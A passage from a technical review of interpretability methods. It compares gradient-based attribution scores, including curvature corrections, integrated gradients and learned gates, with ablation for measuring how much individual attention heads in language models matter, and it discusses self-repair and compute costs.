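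Huang chose five heads using half of the 200 copying prompts and tested them on the other half. Three of the chosen heads were in the first layer, one was in the second and one was in the last. On the test half, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets of other heads from the same layers, and no set of either kind reached 0.412. The ranking of all 144 heads was also very stable between the halves, with a Spearman correlation of 0.974. So noise in the ablation results would explain very little of any large disagreement with a gradient ranking on this task.

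It is much less clear whether the five heads matter for copying in particular. Their average effect on copying was only 0.139 larger than their effect on addition, which implies an effect on addition of 0.273, about two-thirds of the effect on copying. GPT-2 small can't do these sums, so the effect on addition probably reflects general disruption rather than the loss of an ability to add. The 0.139 difference was larger than for most random sets of heads, but not convincingly (p = 0.078), and it shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274) in a rerun with 500 examples per task. DistilGPT2 gave a clearer result, with a difference of 0.492 (p = 0.001).

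Huang used only zero ablation and acknowledges that some of the effects may come from the unnatural activations it produces. The controls show that zeroing these heads does more damage than zeroing others, but they can't show whether the damage comes from losing information or from losing a constant.

### Later layers that make up the difference

Even a correctly placed ablation measures the head's total effect, which combines its direct effect with its indirect effects through later components. If those components make up for part of the loss, which is called self-repair, the total effect is smaller than the direct effect.

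McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the direct effect of each layer with the effect of ablating it in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact and ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. They measured both effects on the logit (raw output score) of the model's preferred next token. They expected ablation to show the larger effects because it can also disrupt later layers, but the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers.

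Two responses explain the gap. After one attention layer was removed, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the answer, which is the "Hydra effect" of the paper's title. Late MLPs that normally lower the preferred token's logit also lowered it less once the layer promoting that token was gone. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues also report 92% for layer 23, but this is the share of variance explained by a straight line relating the direct effect to the later response, so it measures how predictable the response was rather than how much it restored.

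*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair, when a single head is ablated, as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5) = 0.3$. Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated heads in several model families on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B, and found self-repair for many heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

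Some of the repair comes from the final normalisation. If ablation changes the scale that it divides the stream by from $S$ to $S'$, the logit of the right token changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, in this case −0.5. Suppose that removing the head shortens the stream slightly, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. With an original logit of 15, the change is $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, and a 2% change of scale has made up for more than half of the loss. With an original logit of 30, the logit rises by 0.09.

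Rushing and Nanda estimate that when a head is ablated, normalisation alone makes up for around 30% of its direct effect on average, on the tokens where that effect is largest. They consider this figure rough because they had to cap the share on each token between 0 and 100%. The effect of normalisation also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, the residual stream's norm fell on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

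### What the gate derivative includes of the response

The gate derivative covers every path from the head to the output, so it estimates the head's total effect, not its direct effect. But it includes the responses of later components only to first order, as if they kept responding at the same rate until the head was fully removed.

In the table, the head contributes $\xi$ to the logit directly, and one later component adds something that depends on the gate:

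| What the later component writes | Direct effect | Gate estimate of the fall | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $-0.7\,\xi$ | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| $0.7\max(0,\ 1-2\xi)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| $-0.8\max(0,\ \xi-0.5)$ | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The component in the second row cancels 70% of what the head writes, which Rushing and Nanda call erasure. Removing the head also removes the cancellation. This counts as self-repair, but the gate estimate is still exactly right because the response is linear. In the third row, a backup starts working only once the head has lost more than half its strength. The slope at an open gate can't reflect this, so the estimate is larger than the measured effect. In the last row, the suppression stops when the gate is half closed, and the estimate is smaller than the measured effect.

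Whether self-repair counts as evidence against gradients therefore depends on how evenly the response changes as a component is gradually removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report evidence on this for whole layers in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, each layer in the first two-thirds of the network tended to write a vector partly opposed to what the previous layer had written, even with nothing ablated. When they scaled the earlier layer's contribution anywhere between zero and double, the amount of opposition changed almost linearly.

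A roughly linear response would favour the gate derivative. However, Patrawala and colleagues measured the angle between the two layers' contributions, not the loss, and they didn't test single heads. When they removed a contribution entirely, the next layer sometimes switched from opposing it to writing in its direction, most strongly in early layers. They found no such correction in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so the result doesn't apply to the many experiments on GPT-2's heads.

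### An intervention into states the network never enters

The argument for using ablation as the standard is that it changes the network and measures the effect. Li and Janson object to gradients because they are local, and averaging over many inputs doesn't help if each gradient describes only a small neighbourhood. McGrath and colleagues note that earlier researchers proposed ablation as a gold standard for interpretability, but warn against concluding from a small ablation effect that a component is unimportant. With self-repair, a small effect may mean either that the component does little or that other components compensated for its removal.

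Ablation can be a poor yardstick because it puts the network in states that no input produces. Rushing and Nanda point out that models were never trained to respond sensibly to such states, and suspect that some self-repair is a side effect of the intervention. They first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but part of it turned out to come from the arithmetic of normalisation. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation scale fixed during ablation.

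Resample ablation only partly avoids the problem, because an output that is normal for one input can conflict with what the rest of the network has computed from another. Li and Janson argue that nearly every internal intervention is off-distribution, since a network's internal values almost determine each other. They think the useful question is whether the replacement gives later layers misleading information. Training with dropout, which removes components at random, would teach a network to treat zero as a sign that a component is missing, but it would also produce a different network, probably with more duplication between its parts.

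The objection that ablation puts the model in an unnatural state does not apply to the gradient as a measure of sensitivity, because the gradient is computed at a state that a real input produces. It does apply when researchers use the gradient to estimate an ablation effect, since they are then extrapolating to that same unnatural state. For pruning, the objection matters little against zero ablation, because the zero-ablated network is the one that will run. It matters much more when researchers use zero ablation to work out what a head contributes to the intact model.

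| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How does the loss respond to a slight weakening of the head? | Gate derivative |
| What happens if someone deletes the head and puts nothing in its place? | Zero ablation |
| What happens if a fixed bias takes its place? | Mean or optimal ablation |
| How much does the output depend on what the head conveys about this input? | Optimal ablation, with less spoofing than mean or resample ablation |
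| How much does the head itself add to the answer's score? | Direct effect |

A head with a large direct effect and a small total effect belongs in an explanation of how the intact model reaches its answer, even though someone pruning only that head could safely remove it. Neither number predicts the damage if the pruning also removes the components that would have compensated, which can happen with redundant pairs of heads.

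## What corrects the gradient score, and at what cost?

Even after a researcher has chosen what should replace a head's output, the slope of the loss at an open gate can differ greatly from the effect of closing the gate. Some corrections use more of the loss curve between the open and closed gate, and others compare the estimates with a few measured ablation effects. Ablating one head takes only one forward pass, so a correction is worth using only if it improves the scores of many heads with less computation than ablating them all.

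### Following one gate from open to closed

Take again the head that supplies the whole of a margin of 6, so that the loss is $\log(1+e^{-6\xi})$. Closing its gate raises the loss by 0.691. These are the estimates from several methods:

| Method | Estimated effect | Backward passes for this head |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at $\xi = 1$ | 0.015 | 1 |
| Slope and curvature at $\xi = 1$ | 0.059 | 2 |
| Slope at $\xi = 0.5$ | 0.285 | 1 |
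| Average slope at five midpoints | 0.675 | 5 |
| Average slope at ten midpoints | 0.687 | 10 |
| Slope and curvature, in five steps | 0.631 | 10 |
| Ablation | 0.691 | 0 (one forward pass) |

The exact effect is minus the average slope over the path, so sampling the slope at more places brings the estimate closer. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, does this. For one head, it works as follows:

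1. Divide the path from 1 to 0 into equal parts. With five parts, the midpoints are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.
2. Set the head's gate to each midpoint in turn, with every other gate at 1, and run a forward and a backward pass.
3. Average the gate derivatives and change the sign.

For a smooth loss, the estimate approaches the exact value as the number of points grows. If the loss is gently curved, even a single slope at the halfway point has about a quarter of the error left after adding the curvature at $\xi = 1$. The leading error is $\mathcal{L}'''/24$ for the halfway slope and $\mathcal{L}'''/6$ for the curvature correction.

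Integrating along each gate requires separate passes for each head. One backward pass at $\xi = 1$ gives the derivatives for all heads because they share the same starting network, but a network with only head 12 half closed is different from one with only head 13 half closed. For a model with 1,024 heads, ten points per head means 10,240 forward and 10,240 backward passes, while ablating every head takes 1,024 forward passes and has no approximation error. Ablation is therefore the better choice for anyone who wants only the effects of removing whole heads.

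*When Attribution Patching Lies* estimates that integration with ten points per head would take about 25 GPU-days per task for Llama-3.1-8B, and calls this infeasible at that scale. But to report error rates for that model, the researchers had to patch every head anyway, which takes less computation than integration would have.

### Moving all the components together

EAP-IG, a method from a 2024 paper by Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, makes integration practical by moving every component along its path at the same time. *When Attribution Patching Lies* describes each step as mixing every component's original and replacement activations in the same proportion, then computing all the gradients in one backward pass. Ten steps take ten forward and ten backward passes, regardless of the number of heads.

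Scores from the joint path no longer estimate the effect of removing a single head. Suppose two heads each supply 3 to a margin of 6. Removing either one leaves a margin of 3 and raises the loss by 0.046. If both gates close together, the loss rises by 0.691, and each head's score is half of that, 0.345, which is 7.5 times the effect of removing one head. Each head's slope grows as the gates close because the other head is also fading.

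Scores from the joint path may well be more useful for removing many components at once, since they include some of the interactions that single-gate scores miss. A table of single ablations would therefore be an unfair test of them. However, the joint path removes all components in equal proportion, whereas a pruned network keeps some heads fully open.

### Adding the curvature

The curvature correction in *When Attribution Patching Lies* stays at the open gate and adds the curvature term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{L}''(1)$, to the first-order estimate. The full matrix of second derivatives would be far too large to compute, but the correction needs only its product with one vector. In the paper's general form, with $\delta$ for the change in the head's output, the steps are:

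1. Run a forward pass and a backward pass to get the gradient $g$ of the metric with respect to the head's output, keeping a record of how the backward pass computed it.
2. Take the dot product of $g$ and $\delta$, which is the usual first-order estimate.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the head's output. The result is the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$.
4. Take the dot product of $\delta$ and $H\delta$, halve it, and add it to the estimate.

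For zero ablation, $\delta$ is minus the head's output. The correction usually works very well, reducing the median error for single heads from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M, from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 7.4% to 0.8% in Gemma-2-2B.

The curvature correction can also fail badly, because it assumes that the curvature is constant along the whole path. Suppose the head in the running example starts closed and the intervention opens it, which lowers the loss by 0.691. The slope at the closed gate gives a predicted fall of 3, and the curvature term adds 4.5, so the corrected estimate is wrongly a rise of 1.5. If the margin were 8, the corrected estimate would be further from the true change than the uncorrected one.

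The multi-step version reduces this risk by recomputing the slope and curvature along the way. For a gate that closes in $K$ steps:

1. Start at $\xi = 1$ with a running total of zero.
2. Compute the slope and curvature at the current gate value.
3. Add $-\mathcal{L}'(\xi)/K + \mathcal{L}''(\xi)/(2K^2)$ to the total.
4. Lower the gate by $1/K$ and repeat until it reaches 0.

Doubling the number of steps cuts the remaining error to roughly a quarter. In the example where the gate opens, five steps give a fall of 0.632, close to the true fall of 0.691.

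The table shows errors on the five heads with the largest measured effects, under activation patching:

| Model and task | Plain gradient | One curvature step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run | 30.6% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 34.1% |
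| GPT-2, years | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% | 41.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% | 77.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% | 75.1% |

For Pythia-410M on names, a single step more than doubled the error. The paper attributes this to unusually large changes in activation. The multi-step version reduced the error to below that of the plain gradient. In GPT-2 on names, one step fixed much of the misranking described earlier. Head 11 in layer 4 moved from 27th place to 12th, and the corrected top 20 contained the 20 strongest heads.

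No method helps much on the factual tasks, which is odd because integrated gradients along a single head's path should approach the measured effect as the number of points grows. With ten points, the errors are still 41% and 64%. For Pythia-410M on names, going from 10 points to 35 raised the error slightly, from 17.3% to 18.5%. Curvature can't explain an error that remains after integrating over the whole path, unless the path has bends too sharp for ten points to capture. A mismatch between what the researchers estimated and what they measured, or a loss of numerical precision, seems more likely. If so, the large errors on the factual tasks are poor evidence against the slope itself.

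The multi-step correction's advantage over integrated gradients is also smaller than the paper suggests. At ten backward passes per head, the two were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the multi-step correction won on the other two. The paper claims better accuracy for 3.5 times less computation, but this is based on comparing five curvature steps with 35-point integration on the Pythia names task, where 10-point integration had done at least as well. In theory, integration with ten midpoints should have about one-sixteenth of the error of five curvature steps when the loss is smooth, as it does in the worked example (0.0037 against 0.059).

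### Why the curvature is expensive to get for every head

The amount of computation the correction needs depends on whether one Hessian-vector product can serve all the heads. The paper's main text gives a figure of two backward passes per head, but an appendix describes correcting every component at once, by multiplying the Hessian by all the changes together and taking each component's share of the result. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching.

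That shortcut changes the correction. Write $G$ for the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the gates. Closing all gates together in the product gives head $i$ the sum

$$\sum_j G_{ij} = G_{ii} + \sum_{j\neq i} G_{ij}$$

when only its own curvature $G_{ii}$ belongs in a single-removal estimate. Suppose six heads supply 1 each to the margin of 6. Removing one raises the loss by 0.0042. The slope gives 0.0025, and adding the head's own curvature term gives 0.0037. The batched version makes the curvature term six times too large and gives 0.0099, so the correction does more harm than good.

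*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026), which shares two of its researchers with the earlier paper, tests a way around this. It gives every component a random sign $z_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, multiplies $G$ by the vector of signs, and multiplies each entry of the result by that component's own sign. With three components, the first one gets

$$G_{11} + z_1 z_2\,G_{12} + z_1 z_3\,G_{13}$$

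The products of signs are $-1$ as often as $+1$, so the interactions cancel on average over many random draws, but they add noise to any single draw. Across all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on the names task, the typical size of this noise was a median of 77 times the head's own curvature.

Without a shortcut, each head needs its own second backward pass, which takes more computation than a forward pass. For the 1,024 heads of Olmo 3 7B, counting each backward pass as two forward passes, the totals per batch are roughly:

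| Method | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|
| Gate derivatives for all heads | 3 |
| Joint path, ten points | 30 |
| Ablating each head in turn | 1,025 |
| One curvature step for each head | 2,050 |
| Five curvature steps for each head | 25,600 |
| Integrated gradients for each head, ten points | 30,700 |

Curvature corrections were also slower than exact measurement when timed. In the October 2026 paper, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact measurements, partly because the measurements ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one at a time. On a layer of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the same researchers found that four curvature steps for 256 of the neurons took 132 seconds, while patching all 14,336 took 125 seconds.

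Correcting only the suspicious heads saves some of this computation. On GPT-2, *When Attribution Patching Lies* corrected only the heads with a high curvature ratio and got 97% of the benefit of full correction with 28% of the computation. But finding that ratio requires the same curvature that the correction uses, so the saving applies only if the ratio comes from a shared computation that takes less compute. For a short list of suspicious heads, ablating them also takes less compute than correcting their estimates.

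### Different rules for the backward pass

Some methods, such as GIM, keep the single backward pass but change how it treats particular operations. In the table above, GIM's errors for single heads are mostly larger than the plain gradient's. Its list of top heads also matched the measured list less well in 17 of 18 settings. *When Attribution Patching Lies* adds that GIM has a different aim, finding sets of connections that reproduce the model's behaviour, and that poor estimates for single heads don't count against it there.

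RelP (relevance patching) is a 2025 method by Rezaei Jafari, Eberle, Khakzar and Nanda. It replaces the gradients in attribution patching with coefficients from relevance propagation, an older technique for passing credit for the output back through the layers. Like GIM, it takes about as much computation as the plain gradient. *When Attribution Patching Lies* left RelP out of its comparison because RelP works on components of a different size, so those results don't show whether it would improve scores for single heads.

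### Learning from measured errors

Guided-AP, the main proposal in the October 2026 paper, uses sampling instead of calculus. Measuring one component exactly also reveals the error in its gradient estimate, and that error may provide information about the unmeasured components.

The errors showed three patterns. First, a few components account for most of the error. In a demonstration on GPT-2, the worst four accounted for 80% of it. Second, the errors of different components tend to have the same sign within a prompt. In Gemma-2-9B, at least three-quarters of the errors in a layer shared a sign in roughly half of all cases. Third, a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt. For attention heads, the errors in one half of the calibration prompts correlated with those in the other half at 0.57 to 0.81.

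The logistic loss in the running example would by itself produce shared signs among helpful heads. Guided-AP uses a different metric, the gap between two answers' scores, so its shared sign must come from the network.

For a single prompt with a budget of 256 measurements, the method is:

1. Compute gradient estimates for all components and sort them by size into eight equal groups.
2. Measure 64 components chosen at random, eight from each group.
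3. Find the median error in this sample and add it to every unmeasured estimate.
4. Spend the other 192 measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same running time on the largest estimates alone. Taking the median error from the components with the largest estimates, instead of from a random sample, nearly doubled the total error on two of three tasks, because those components' errors are not typical of the rest.

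They did not test this version on attention heads. It would do little to improve a ranking of heads, because it adds the same number to every unmeasured estimate and so leaves their order unchanged.

For heads, the researchers used the regularity across prompts. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts per task, choosing the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt. They then used the results in two ways on 100 new prompts. They predicted which heads would have large errors and measured those. Separately, they added each head's average calibration error to its average gradient estimate, without any exact measurements on the new prompts.

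The table shows the change in error for heads, so negative numbers are improvements. The first two columns are relative to measuring the largest estimates with the same total compute, projected over 10,000 prompts, and the last column is relative to uncorrected averages.

| Model and task | Choosing 16 heads to measure | Choosing 128 heads to measure | Correcting the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, names | −12% | −7% | +5% |
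| Qwen3-8B, facts | +20% | −2% | −75% |
| Qwen3-8B, verb agreement | −3% | −4% | −19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, names | +29% | −12% | +52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, facts | +18% | +2% | −79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verb agreement | −2% | −3% | −25% |

Correcting the averages worked very well for facts but made them much worse for names in Qwen2.5-7B. The verb-agreement gains were not statistically established. A correction to an average helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 reduces its size to 0.05, but a correction of 0.25 increases it to 0.15. The calibration set made such mistakes more likely because it included measurements of a head only on prompts where the head's estimate was large, and the errors there may differ from those on other prompts. Only 10–28% of heads were measured at all.

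Still, the same 1,600 measured effects were more useful for correcting the gradient averages than for estimating effects directly. Averaging the measured effects without the gradients gave 6 to 15 times as much error.

The calibration is worth doing only in projects that use many prompts. Where it helped to correct the averages, the projected break-even point was between about 500 and 2,700 prompts. When it was used to choose which heads to measure, the projected break-even point at the smallest budget was between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts. On 100 prompts, measuring more heads was always better. Most studies of a single behaviour use a few hundred prompts at most.

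### Learning the gates

The methods so far all start from the intact network or from a path chosen in advance. A researcher can instead train the gates while keeping the model's weights fixed. If the gates start open, the first step of ordinary gradient descent moves each gate in proportion to the negative of its derivative. The next derivatives are computed at the new gate values, so they depend on how all the other gates have moved.

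Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, trained gates between 0 and 1 to minimise the usual next-token loss on a task. A head that makes no difference to the loss gets no push in either direction, so its final gate value would mean nothing. They therefore trained the gates without any extra pressure at first, and then continued from that point twice, once with a small reward for open gates and once with a small reward for closed ones. Call the results $G^+$ and $G^-$:

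| Role of the head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: the task needs it | High | High | $G^-$ |
| Interfering: the task goes better without it | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant: it can stay or go | High | Low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ |

Fitting the gates takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. In four Llama 3 models, about 63–65% of heads scored as mostly irrelevant to syntax and common-sense questions, compared with 39% for mathematics. When the researchers switched gates between 1 and 0 in order of score, the model's log-probability for the right answer changed in the expected direction. But other heads were already closed in this gated network, so the test doesn't show what each head would do in the intact model.

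The roles also depended heavily on the random seed. On syntax tasks, 72.8% of the heads in the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model were facilitating in at least one of ten runs, but only 0.7% were facilitating in all ten. Roles were more stable on mathematics tasks, where 18–38% of heads were facilitating in every run.

The duplicate pair from earlier, with performance $\min(1,\ \xi_1+\xi_2)$, shows how this can happen. A reward for open gates keeps both heads at 1. With a reward for closed gates, the fit can keep only the first head, only the second, or part of each, as long as the gates add up to 1. The first head may therefore come out as facilitating in one run and irrelevant in another. Neither result is wrong, and both show that the two heads can't be removed together, which the single-gate scores for this pair don't show.

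Nam and colleagues also compared their scores with activation patching. Heads that patching had identified as important scored much higher for facilitation than other heads. For this comparison, they used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 runs, which favours heads that belong to any of the possible working sets.

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trained one ranking of components to work at every level of pruning. Each training step picks a random number of components to keep and sets the gates to sum to that number, with higher-scoring components more open. The removed share of each component is replaced with its value on a contrasting prompt. Training then adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. They prove that the expected result of one step of plain gradient descent is a form of integrated gradients along a joint path, so the method differs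 from EAP-IG by training further.

On *MIB*, the circuit-finding benchmark, the learned ranking beat every other method Arora and colleagues tested, including a ranking by the measured effect of patching each component alone. Exact measurements of single components are evidently not the best guide to which set to keep. However, the rankings from the learned method, single patching and the other strong methods were similar. Rankings from the weaker gradient methods differed from the learned ranking on MLP blocks but not clearly on attention heads, which is mildly encouraging for gradient scores on heads.

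The size of the win also calls for some caution. The benchmark measures how much of the gap between two answers remains when only the chosen components keep their original values. A ranking whose chosen sets exactly reproduced the model's gap at every size would score about 1. On the public leaderboard, the learned ranking scored 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95, so both had found components that favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. The learned ranking's training rewards finding such components. On a second measure, which only checks whether the right answer still scores higher than the other, the learned ranking was sometimes slightly behind integrated gradients.

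Tanyel and Ayvaz document a similar effect for trained directions in a model's internal state. In one small model, patching a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, to target the real effect instead of rewarding a larger one. They did not study head gates, but any learned score may be inflated in the same way if its training rewards larger effects.

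### Screening, then measuring

For single-head effects, the most economical correction is usually to measure the heads that matter and leave the other estimates alone. Kramár and colleagues recommend going down the list in order of the absolute gradient estimate and patching each component directly, which removes the false positives. To check for false negatives, they then patch random subsets of whatever remains. For head ablation, a version of this could go as follows:

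1. Choose the replacement and the metric, and compute the first-order estimate that matches them, with one forward and one backward pass per batch.
2. Rank the heads by the size of the estimate and ablate them one at a time from the top. Go well past the number of heads needed, since the seventh most important head in GPT-2 came 27th by gradient.
3. Ablate a random sample of the remaining heads, to see how large their effects usually are and how far off the estimates are.
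4. Divide the heads that are still unmeasured into groups and ablate each group together.

Olmo 3 7B has 1,024 heads. Directly measuring the top 100 and a random 100 of the other 924 gives only a weak guarantee against missed heads. If none of the random 100 has a large effect, one can be 95% confident that at most 25 of the 924 do. Ruling out even a single missed head at the same confidence would require measuring about 95% of the 924.

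Removing heads in groups is a more efficient way to search for one large effect. The remaining 824 heads form ten groups of about 82. If removing a sampled head raised the loss by 0.001 on average and effects roughly add up, removing a group should raise it by about 0.08. A group containing a missed head with an effect of 0.5 would stand out, and repeatedly halving that group would find the head in about seven rounds. If the damage disappears when the group is split, the group probably contains heads that compensate for each other, which ablating heads one at a time would not have revealed. The effects of a helpful and a harmful head in the same group can cancel out, so repeating the search with different groups is worthwhile.

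The whole procedure takes about 215 forward passes per batch, plus a few more for any group that needs splitting. This is around a fifth of the computation needed to ablate every head. For a model the size of BERT or GPT-2, with 144 heads, the procedure saves little computation, and ablating every head is simpler. Anyone pruning should also remove the planned set of heads together and measure the loss, because the pruned network is the one they intend to use.
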